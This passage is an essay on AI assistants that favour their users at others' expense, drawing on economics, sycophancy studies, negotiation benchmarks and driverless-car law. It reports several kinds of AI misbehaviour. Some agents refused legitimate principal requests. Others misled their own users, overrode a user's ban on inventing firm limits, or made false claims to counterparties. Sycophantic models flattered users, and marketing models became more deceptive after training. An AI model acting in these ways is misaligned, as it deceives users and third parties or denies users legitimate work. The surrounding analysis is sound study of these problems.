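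The type of competition can reverse the result. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found that delegation makes companies behave more like perfect competitors when they compete on quantity, but more like a cartel when they compete on price. Fershtman and Judd likewise found that owners competing on price with differentiated products pay managers less for selling an extra unit than that unit adds to profit.

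Suppose two sellers have similar products and no costs, and the number of units each sells is 33 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both maximise profit, each charges 22, sells 22 units and earns 484. Now suppose each seller tells its agent to maximise profit as if every sale cost 3. Both agents raise their price to 24, and each seller sells 21 units and earns 504. Both earn more because when one seller charges more, the other can charge more too. If only one seller used such an agent, it would still earn about 486, and its rival would earn about 502.

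Both sellers gain from delegating, so they face no dilemma, but buyers pay more. These two examples also complicate the case for making companies disclose their agents' goals. In Erlei's experiment, disclosure helped buyers because it let them avoid self-interested sellers. Here, disclosure lets sellers influence each other, which would help buyers if the sellers competed on quantity but hurt them if the sellers competed on price.

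Sellers may not need to choose such goals themselves. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI company could bring in collusion by the "backdoor" by selling competing businesses agents that keep prices high. Each business might buy the agent simply because it earned more with it, and the agent would serve all the businesses well at their customers' expense.

Uncertainty also weakens strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd found that owners depart less from profit maximisation when they are unsure of costs in advance, and more when the companies' costs tend to move together. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind against data on executives' pay at real companies and did not confirm its predictions. The effects of profits and sales on pay varied significantly between companies and industries.

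None of these conditions protects Ben from an assistant that simply favors Ana. If her assistant takes the early appointment, she benefits whether or not he knows its goals, and she has no reason to override it. The conditions matter when she wants an assistant tougher than she is, hoping Ben will back down.

### Competition among AI providers

The models so far let each principal choose any goal, but most people will choose among products that a few companies have built for their own reasons. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can make such products serve their users even if no company shares the user's goals.

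In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. In the invented numbers below, drug A is better for a particular patient, and each company adds 8 to the value of its own drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 10 | 6 |
| Value to company A | 18 | 6 |
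| Value to company B | 10 | 14 |
| Average of the two companies | 14 | 10 |

Because the two companies' biases cancel out, their average is exactly 4 above the doctor's value for both drugs, so it ranks the drugs as she does and by the same margin. Collina and colleagues' main assumption generalizes this. Some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus or minus a constant, must come within a small error ε of the user's own goal for every action and every state of the world. No weight can be negative.

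In the simplest version of Collina and colleagues' game, every provider first commits to how its model will converse. The user evaluates the models, consults the one that will help her most, and then decides what to do. The providers gain or lose according to her decision. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, with a shortfall of at most 2ε.

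To prove this, suppose the user's current outcome were more than 2ε worse for her than the one a perfectly aligned provider would produce. Any provider could then win her over by offering the model that the aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium no provider gains by changing its model, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The current outcome must therefore also do at least as well by any weighted average of the providers' goals. But one such average is within ε of the user's own goal, so she can't prefer the aligned outcome by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

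In the doctor's case, then, a model that always recommended drug B could not last. Company A would do better by offering an honest model, which would recommend the company's drug to the patients who needed it, and the doctor would switch to it.

The result depends on the companies having different biases. If company A left the market, nothing would offset company B's bias. Competition also wouldn't remove a bias that all the companies shared, such as wanting doctors to prescribe a drug even when patients would do better without one.

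Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of biased models can match a person's judgments better than any single model does. In one test, they gave a language model 100 prompts for rating films and compared its ratings with the average human rating. The best weighted combination had 71% to 75% less squared error than the best single version, depending on how they restricted the weights. A simple average did worse than the best single version. These results support the assumption about goals, but the models weren't competing for anyone.

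The paper also simulates small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and she usually gained significantly when a second provider joined the first. However, the paper acknowledges that equilibria of the full game are very hard to compute, and that it assumes a user who correctly interprets everything the models tell her. Real users may choose a model that flatters them, which would change what providers compete on.

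### Many users and personalised models

The first paper's model has only one user, or many with identical goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to users with different goals in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They assume that each provider's goal is approximately a sum of separate parts, each depending on what one user does, and that each user's goal is approximately a weighted combination of the parts that concern her, again with no negative weights.

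Under these assumptions, if providers can personalise their models for each user, every user does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what every competing provider knows. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the models are almost useless.

A simplified version of their example has two providers and two users. Both users want to learn a fact that only the providers know, and a user who doesn't learn it takes a safe option worth very little. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 acts on the fact and 2/3 if user 2 takes the safe option. Provider 2's gains are the same with the users swapped. With a single public model, telling one user means telling both, so a provider that reveals the fact gets 1/3. If both providers stay silent, each gets 2/3 and neither user learns the fact.

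With personalised models, each provider can tell the fact only to the user it wants to inform. But the other provider informs the other user, so both users learn the fact and each provider gets only 1/3. The providers are now in a social dilemma of their own, and the users benefit, much as buyers did when aggressive sellers competed. Collina and colleagues make a similar comparison with companies that set a separate price for each customer, which can force them into a price war.

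A public model can also serve everyone well, but only under stronger assumptions. One result from Collina and colleagues requires that the relevant providers' goals be approximately weighted sums of the users' goals, and that each provider have a model that is best for all users at once, such as one that reveals everything it knows. They tested the assumption about goals on American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. It fitted about 30% to 40% less well than the weaker assumption, and some groups were consistently harder to match than others.

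### Harm that the guarantees leave out

In both papers, a user's utility, meaning how well things go by her own standards, depends on her own action and the state of the world, but not on what other users do. If she cares about other people, a model that serves her will take them into account as much as she does. Any harm to others that she doesn't take into account is an externality, which the guarantees don't limit.

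The problem is clearest in the second paper's result about newcomers. Collina and colleagues prove that with personalised models, adding a user with any preferences leaves the existing users' guarantees intact, but they assume that her actions don't affect the other users. That assumption fails at a clinic, where a new patient whose assistant favours her competes with the others for the same appointments.

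Suppose 100 patients use assistants that advise them perfectly on how to get seen sooner. Following the advice gives a patient 1 but takes 0.02 from each of the other 99, so each patient gains by following it whatever the others do. If all 100 follow it, each ends up with 1 − 99 × 0.02 = −0.98, compared with 0 if nobody does. Every patient is worse off even though every assistant gave its own user the best advice it could, which is what competition between providers is intended to achieve.

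Competition could make this harder to avoid. If every provider cared about third parties, that shared concern would work like the drug companies' shared bias. No weighted average of their goals would match the goal of a user who didn't care, so the theorem would not rule out all of them withholding advice that harms others. But a single provider that cared only about its users would restore the guarantee, because all the weight in the average could go to that provider. If its model were as capable as the others, a user who wanted the harmful advice could get it even if every other provider refused.

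## What products and markets show

Car buyers have been making a version of Ana's choice with their own money for decades, since a heavier car protects the people inside it but endangers the people it hits. AI assistants are newer, but there is now some evidence from their users, their developers and the agents themselves.

### Heavier cars

Sudden changes in speed injure people in crashes. Suppose two 3,000-pound cars, each going 35 miles per hour, collide head-on and lock together. Both stop, so each changes speed by 35 mph. If one of them weighs 4,000 pounds instead, its speed changes by only 30 mph, but it pushes the lighter car backwards, changing that car's speed by 40 mph. The people in the lighter car could have reduced this to 35 mph by buying a 4,000-pound car too.

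So a heavier car is safer for its owner whatever other people drive. But in this simplified crash, two heavy cars protect their occupants no better than two light ones, since each car again changes speed by 35 mph. If every driver buys a heavier car, the advantages cancel out, as they do for patients who all have partial assistants. This is a dilemma because drivers still pay for bigger cars and more fuel, and people who walk or cycle face more dangerous traffic.

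SUVs and pickups also tend to be taller and stiffer than ordinary cars, which adds to the damage they do in a crash. In 2003 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that SUVs posed 1.71 times as much injury risk to people in other vehicles as cars did. Anderson and Auffhammer, in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50% if the victim's own car stays the same weight.

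White (2004) found in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* that for each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved others. At that rate, a buyer who cared only about safety should have bought a smaller vehicle if she counted a stranger's death even a quarter as heavily as a death in her own car.

Americans have increasingly bought larger vehicles. Light trucks, a category that includes SUVs, pickups and minivans, have gone from a minority of new vehicles sold in the United States in the 1970s to a large majority today. These buyers paid for their choices, unlike the people in the driverless-car surveys.

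What they were paying for is less clear. People also buy SUVs for the space, the view or the looks, and many buyers have probably never thought about what their car would do to somebody else's in a crash. Their purchases show that people will accept a danger to strangers that they neither see nor pay for. Accepting that danger is enough to produce the bad outcome, but it isn't the same as wanting a product because it puts them ahead of strangers.

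### Assistants that flatter

Developers don't label their assistants partial or impartial, so researchers have to infer demand for each kind from the behaviour users like. The best evidence is about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Other cases described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved in 47% of the replies that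 took a clear position.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for people who only imagined a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

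People still preferred the sycophantic models. They rated their replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the models more, and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

The third party in these cases is the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel, who misses out on an apology. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention that person's point of view. But this partiality is mild, because the model only talks. Such replies may not serve the user's interests either, if she loses a friend. And each participant used only one kind of model, so nobody had to choose between them or pay for one.

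Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This fits Miazek and Bocian's finding that people see decisions in their favour as fairer. It also suggests that assistants that favour their users could spread without anyone asking for one. Ana could want an impartial assistant, try two, and keep the one that agreed with her because it seemed more impartial.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem. Developers optimise models for users' immediate satisfaction, and flattery increases it.

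### Competing for an audience

When a company uses an assistant to sell things, the company is the principal and the customers are third parties. The customers still influence the assistant's behaviour, because the company will keep whatever makes them buy.

El and Zou (2025) simulated this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages and, in a second version, on the audience's reasoning as well.

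The models had instructions to stay truthful. A third language model then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often it found false or misleading claims.

| Type of claim | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
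| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a differently trained version of Llama. The 6.3% gain means that the first version won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained model, and its rate of misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. In the other version, the 14.0% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

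Deception and success didn't always rise together, either. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half after training on winning pitches, yet its sales barely increased. On social media, Llama gained readers while spreading less disinformation. In most other cases both rose, but the results don't show that the false claims caused the success.

El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the sales gain, at least, was not limited to simulated customers.

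These gains came from competing against a model without the training. If two sellers both train their assistants this way, they can't both win more than half the contests, so most of the advantage should disappear, while any extra false claims would remain. A manager could cause this without wanting to deceive anyone, just by choosing the assistant with the best sales figures.

### What developers ask of their models

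Developers may restrain an assistant even when going further would please users or increase sales. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a used-car sale that is a good test of developers' published rules. Suppose Ana is selling her car for $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She tells her assistant not to reveal her minimum or her eagerness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take.

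An impartial assistant would treat a sale at $12,000 and one at $15,000 as equally good, because the price only moves money between Ana and the buyer. It would favor the sale if the car was worth more to the buyer than to Ana, and it might reveal the lowest price she would accept to avoid losing the deal.

Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude represents only Ana but should still be honest and considerate toward the buyer. It could refuse to reveal the $12,000 minimum, but it shouldn't claim that Ana would never go below $14,000. If the buyer also uses an AI agent, Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return. Claude doesn't have to follow that agent's instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it is adversarial.

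OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values well enough to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation. Care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

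In Ana's sale, this probably leads to the same conduct as Anthropic's rules. She intends to keep her minimum secret, the norms of bargaining allow it, and honesty rules out inventing a higher minimum.

OpenAI has also explained, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, why its models should not act as impartial judges of everyone's welfare. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company does want to prevent serious harm to third parties, but a high price for a used car does not amount to that. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

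Microsoft's stated principles are more general. dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants systems that are subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests. Ana and the buyer are both people, so a principle that puts people in charge of AI doesn't specify how much Ana's assistant should weigh the buyer's interests, even though it would let Ana call off the sale at any time.

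The case gets harder if Ana tells her assistant that the gearbox slips and asks it to keep quiet. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to honesty would stop the assistant from telling the buyer that the gearbox is fine. It is less obvious whether the assistant should volunteer the fault, because consideration for the buyer conflicts with loyalty to Ana.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe an assistant that takes its user's side within limits, like a lawyer who serves a client but may not lie to the court. How firm those limits are depends partly on who can change them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. The company also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document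 describes.

### How agents treat the other side

Several companies already offer agents that deal with outsiders on their users' behalf. Li works for one of them, Pine AI, whose agent negotiates bills and disputes charges by phone. Google has a service that calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability.

Li and Shi argue that language models are poorly suited to this work because they are trained to help whoever they are talking to. This makes an assistant pleasant when it is talking to the person it works for, but it also makes the assistant give in to a buyer who says "take it or leave it". If Li and Shi are right, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested side with their users only because the user is usually the one talking to them.

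Li and Shi built PrincipalBench to measure an agent's loyalty to its principal. It is a set of conversations in which a counterparty probes, flatters or pressures the agent. The agent fails if it reveals a secret, concedes too much, hints that its principal is desperate, or mishandles other people's confidential information. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from its principal, so an agent can't get a good score by refusing everything.

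The study tested 13 models on 36 of these tasks, each under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of trials. They leaked information in 3%. The nine models that failed least leaked information in 12% of trials and refused legitimate requests in 14%. On 24 tasks written later, those nine leaked information in 18% of trials.

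Most of these models were therefore fairly loyal, though far from perfectly so. Li and Shi tried to improve them with detailed instructions and with further training, but each method reduced one kind of failure and increased the other. The benchmark's six categories do not include lying to the counterparty, so a developer who trained a model only to score well on it would have no reason to protect the buyer.

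### A marketplace run by agents

Unlike the invented used-car conversations, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. AI agents then negotiated for them in an office chat channel without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in and exchanged the goods.

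Some participants wanted a tough negotiator, and one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to seem nice because the other traders were his co-workers. The choice made little measurable difference. Aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

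This result doesn't rule out a benefit from aggressive instructions. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed in other ways. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The market was also designed to be friendly. Anthropic notes that another study found that instructions affect how well agents perform.

The quality of the model mattered more. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than one with Haiku. The median item sold for $12.

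Both models were working for their own principals, so Opus's advantage came from skill rather than greater partiality. But it creates a similar race, because each side has a reason to upgrade. If the seller alone upgrades to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, it falls by $2.45, leaving it only $0.23 above where it started. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. This may have created some value, though some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

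People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

This gives reason to doubt that customers will reward whichever assistant favours them most. Users can feel flattery immediately, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, but someone who sells a few items a year can't tell whether her agent got her $2.68 less than it could have. Consumers may therefore reward assistants that sound loyal more than assistants that get good terms. A company that makes thousands of deals can average the results, so it is more likely to notice an agent that gives too much away and replace it.

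### Agents whose users take part

The agents in Project Deal worked alone, but many people will want to supervise theirs. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervision changes how agents bargain. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a car and the division of $100. In some runs, both agents worked from written preferences. In others, one agent could also consult a user, who had to approve the final deal. A language model played the user.

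On average, the side with a user earned 13.7% more. Its agent usually made smaller concessions and, in some games, opened with a more extreme offer. In the game where two players divided $100, the side with a user earned 25.9% more, and all of the extra money had to come from its opponent or from deals that would otherwise have failed. In the two games where both players could gain by trading things they valued differently, having a user made no clear difference to earnings. Users seem to have helped mostly when the players were competing over who got more.

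The agents also became more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand, doing so in 2.9% of negotiations without a user and 17.4% with one. In one case, the user said a figure was only a target and warned the agent against making up a firmer limit, but the agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Schelling described this kind of commitment, but here the user had forbidden it. In general, the tactic barely improved the results.

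Agents with a user misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, in 5.5% of negotiations compared with 2.6% for agents without one. Most of the increase was in false statements about the state of the negotiation, such as exaggerating how far an offer had moved. Some of these were probably mistakes, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that a user's influence makes an agent more ruthless. Invented urgency, which looks more deliberate, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

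The agents' misbehaviour brought no measurable gain. When the user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misbehaved towards the other side in 3.7% of negotiations. The extra earnings came from the users' information and firmness, so a developer could remove the misbehaviour without making the product less attractive to users. Agents misled their own users even more often, in 14.3% of negotiations, so users would have a reason to welcome the change.

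Because a model played the users, these results show how agents respond to supervision, not what real people would ask for. They suggest that tests of unsupervised agents, including PrincipalBench and Project Deal, may understate how hard agents will bargain when people take part.

### What pushes back

The market appears to lean towards assistants that take their users' side. Users like them, companies sell agents that negotiate for their customers, and developers' own rules call for some loyalty. The market leans less clearly towards ruthless assistants, since aggressive instructions brought no clear gain in Project Deal and misleading the other side brought none in Pan and colleagues' games. Three other pressures might limit how far assistants favor their users.

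Reputation is one reason a developer may act on behaviour that each user would have tolerated or even enjoyed, since it has a single reputation to protect across many millions of conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC report about a "dangerously" sycophantic ChatGPT update, which OpenAI withdrew. But people have to be able to see the behaviour. Users can post screenshots of absurd flattery, but other people can't see that an assistant booked an appointment it didn't need. Users may also care about their own reputations when they expect to meet the people affected. The participant in Project Deal who wanted to seem nice was going to meet the other traders at work, but most people whose agents compete for the same appointment never meet.

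Companies that might be liable for their agents' lies also have a reason to prevent them. El and Zou point out that Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive sales practices in the United States. After training, one of their models described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material, and they think such a claim could be unlawful. The law does much less to limit partiality without deception. Driving a hard bargain is usually legal, and regulators are unlikely to pursue a patient who holds a spare appointment.

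Counterparties can also refuse to deal. In Erlei's markets, buyers who could see sellers' objectives mostly avoided the self-interested models. A clinic could turn away assistants that hold spare appointment slots, if it could recognise them. If it couldn't, it might block all patients' agents, including assistants that don't hold spare slots. Emory's chief AI officer has suggested health systems may have to do this. Some assistants would also be wary counterparties themselves, because Anthropic's rules allow Claude to treat adversarial agents with suspicion.

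These pressures did little to stop the growth of heavy cars. SUVs carry too little stigma to deter most buyers, a driver who didn't cause a crash usually owes nothing for the extra harm her car's weight did, and a pedestrian has no deal with the driver to refuse. Assistants are easier to restrain in one respect, because they usually need somebody's agreement to get anything done. Ana's assistant can't book a slot unless the clinic accepts the booking, or sell her car unless the buyer accepts the price. But it doesn't need Ben's agreement to take an appointment he needed more than Ana did. He has no deal to refuse and probably no legal claim, and he will see only that the clinic has nothing free until next week.

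## Mandates: whom the law could require an assistant to serve

Ben can't stop Ana's assistant from taking the slot, but a legislature could require every assistant to take his interests into account. The best-developed argument for such a law concerns cars. Gogoll and Müller (2017) compared letting each owner choose how a driverless car should behave in a crash (a personal ethics setting) with fixing one rule for every car by law (a mandatory ethics setting). They argued that personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. They concluded that a mandatory setting would be in people's own interest, even if nobody wants to ride in a car that might sacrifice them.

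### One compulsory crash setting

Here is a simple version of the argument with invented numbers. Suppose every unavoidable crash forces a car to kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians. If people don't differ in how often they ride or walk, a person caught up in such a crash has a one in six chance of being the passenger. The table shows her chance of dying.

| | Other cars minimise casualties | Other cars protect their passengers |
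|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises casualties | 1 in 6 | Certain |
| Her car protects her | None | 5 in 6 |

A self-protective car lowers a buyer's risk by one sixth, whatever the other cars do. But if everyone buys one, her risk is 5 in 6, compared with 1 in 6 if nobody does. She therefore has a selfish reason to vote for a law that bans self-protective cars for everyone, including her.

Gogoll and Müller describe their approach as contractarian, meaning that it justifies a rule by showing that the people bound by it would have reason to agree to it. The argument is attractive because it doesn't rely on generosity, but it works only if everyone gains. Someone who hardly ever walks could lose from a casualty-minimising rule. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether the rule should count pedestrians or only people in vehicles. Leaving pedestrians out would make agreement among car owners easier,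 but it would disadvantage the people cars endanger most.

They prefer a law to an agreement among manufacturers because car makers are spread around the world and would find it especially hard to agree on a standard that their customers disliked. They also consider that a nervous passenger could exploit the law by paying others to ride with her, because a car with more people in it is less likely to be sacrificed. They think this is unlikely to matter much. Ana could exploit a similar law for assistants at no cost, by telling hers that a sore throat is agony.

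*Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* rejects a compulsory setting and recommends an "Ethical Knob" that lets the passenger choose among moral principles. The manufacturer would be responsible only for making the car follow her choice. If Gogoll and Müller are right, most passengers would set the knob to protect themselves. The survey by Takaguchi and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because more participants chose the casualty-minimising car than the self-protective one.

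*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. Such a car may be hard to build. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars distribute risk among road users even in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone intends them to, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem. For example, a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry has to leave more room on one side or the other, so it would favour somebody even without an explicit rule.

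### When a mandate costs more than it adds

Bonnefon and colleagues objected that a casualty-minimising mandate could put people off driverless cars and so delay a technology that saves lives. Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how many people it puts off and how much good the mandate does. Let *b* be the benefit to society from each person who adopts the technology, and *u* the extra benefit per adopter from the mandate. If *s*(free) is the share of people who adopt without a mandate and *s*(mandate) the share who adopt with one, the mandate pays only if

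*s*(mandate) × (*b* + *u*) > *s*(free) × *b*

Suppose, as an illustration, that half of people would adopt without the mandate and 40% with it, and that *b* is 100. Then 0.4 × (100 + *u*) must exceed 50, so *u* must exceed 25. The crash rule would have to do more than a quarter as much good as the car itself. That seems unlikely if most of the car's benefit comes from avoiding crashes and the rule applies only when a crash is unavoidable. If the mandate lowered adoption only from 50% to 49%, *u* would have to exceed only about 2.

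The Americans' median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a mandate and 21 with one. If these figures were market shares, *u* would have to exceed 181. But they aren't market shares, and Takaguchi and colleagues' British results suggest that the impartial rule may not explain the whole drop.

A delay in adoption is also temporary. Suppose the mandate holds adoption at 40% for five years, after which it reaches the 50% it would have reached without the mandate, and *u* is 5. For each member of the population, society gets 0.4 × 105 = 42 a year instead of 50, so it loses 40 over the five years. It then gains 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 a year and makes up the loss after another 16 years. A government that cared about the long run might accept this, although the later gains would not help the people who died in the meantime. If Krügel and Uhl are right about ordinary traffic, a rule on how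 cars distribute risk could add much more than one that applied only to rare crashes.

The calculation fits assistants less well, partly because *b* may be very different. A car that crashes less often also protects the people around it, so third parties lose out whenever a mandate deters a buyer. An assistant that competes for appointments helps its user partly by making other people worse off. In the earlier example of 100 patients with perfect advice, *b* was −0.98, so society would have been better off if a mandate had deterred people from using assistants. Assistants also do plenty of work that takes nothing from anybody, such as filling in tax forms, and a broad mandate could put those benefits at risk. A mandate that covered only tasks like booking scarce appointments would be safer.

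The other difference is that people who dislike a mandated assistant can switch to another one. Some AI models have downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and modify these models. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that malicious users can get models that were never trained to refuse harmful requests, as commercial models are, though running them often takes hardware and technical skill.

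People may not need much skill to run their own AI agents. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes how OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, became popular in the United States and China within months of its release in November 2025. It came out without safety guardrails, and the Chinese authorities restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies because of security risks. Governments can probably enforce such a rule more easily in a bank than in a home like Ana's.

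The objection about lost benefits no longer applies if the 10% who reject the mandated assistant all switch to an unregulated one that is just as useful. The total is then 0.4 × (100 + *u*) + 0.1 × 100, or 50 + 0.4*u*, so the mandate is a net benefit if *u* is above zero.

But switching also brings the dilemma back. In the appointment example, if Ana obeys the law and Ben switches to a partial assistant, she gets 1 and he gets 4. She would get 2 if she broke the law too. So when a mandate is easy to evade, people who obey it make a sacrifice for everyone else's benefit, which the mandate was supposed to prevent.

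Enforcement would be easier if clinics could tell which assistant they were dealing with. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent currently logs in with its user's details, so it looks like the user. They want agents to carry verifiable credentials showing who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. A clinic could then turn away unregistered agents. The credentials would not show how much weight an agent gave to Ben, though, so somebody would still have to test the registered ones.

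A law could also regulate what happens at the clinic instead of what the assistant cares about. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) lists the interfaces through which programs make requests of each other among the main safeguards, and argues that this kind of software design can control agents in ways arguably stronger than the legal discipline of human agents. A booking system that refused to give any patient a second slot would stop Ana from holding a spare, whichever model she used, but it would not stop her assistant from exaggerating her symptoms.

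### What the law requires of driverless cars

Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive law on driverless cars, and an ethics commission helped prepare for it. In 2017 the commission proposed that cars should never choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another, but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It also said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which appears to protect pedestrians from being sacrificed for a car's passengers.

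The commission's members could not agree on a consistent justification for these rules. Its report treats every individual as sacrosanct and concludes that nobody has a duty to die for others. But it also says that programming which lowered everyone's risk equally would have been in the interest even of the people it later sacrificed, as long as nobody knew in advance who they would be. This second argument, the veil of ignorance, is close to Gogoll and Müller's.

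Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 settled less than the commission had tried to. It requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, which must put human life above other interests and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act neither prohibits offsetting in general nor requires a car to save the larger number of people.

A 2022 government decree added that when a driverless car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside it, it must not treat those people's protection as less important. A Mercedes representative had earlier said that the company's driverless cars would put their occupants first.

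When a passenger's safety conflicts with a pedestrian's, German law therefore rules out the self-protective car. The weight *w* that a car puts on a stranger relative to its passenger must be at least 1. The law doesn't specify whether a car must kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians, so it doesn't require cars to minimise casualties. A car that always favoured pedestrians might also comply. A similar law for assistants would forbid Ana's assistant from putting her first, but wouldn't determine how to choose between Ben and another patient.

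International rules have focused on whether automated cars are safe enough. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. According to the text reposted by Lexploria, such a system must not endanger the car's occupants "or any other road users". This requirement protects both groups but does not specify which to prioritize when the car has to endanger one of them.

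In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This test limits the total risk, so two cars could both pass even if one put more of it on pedestrians and the other put more on its passengers. A new regulation also doesn't bind countries that have given notice that they disagree, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

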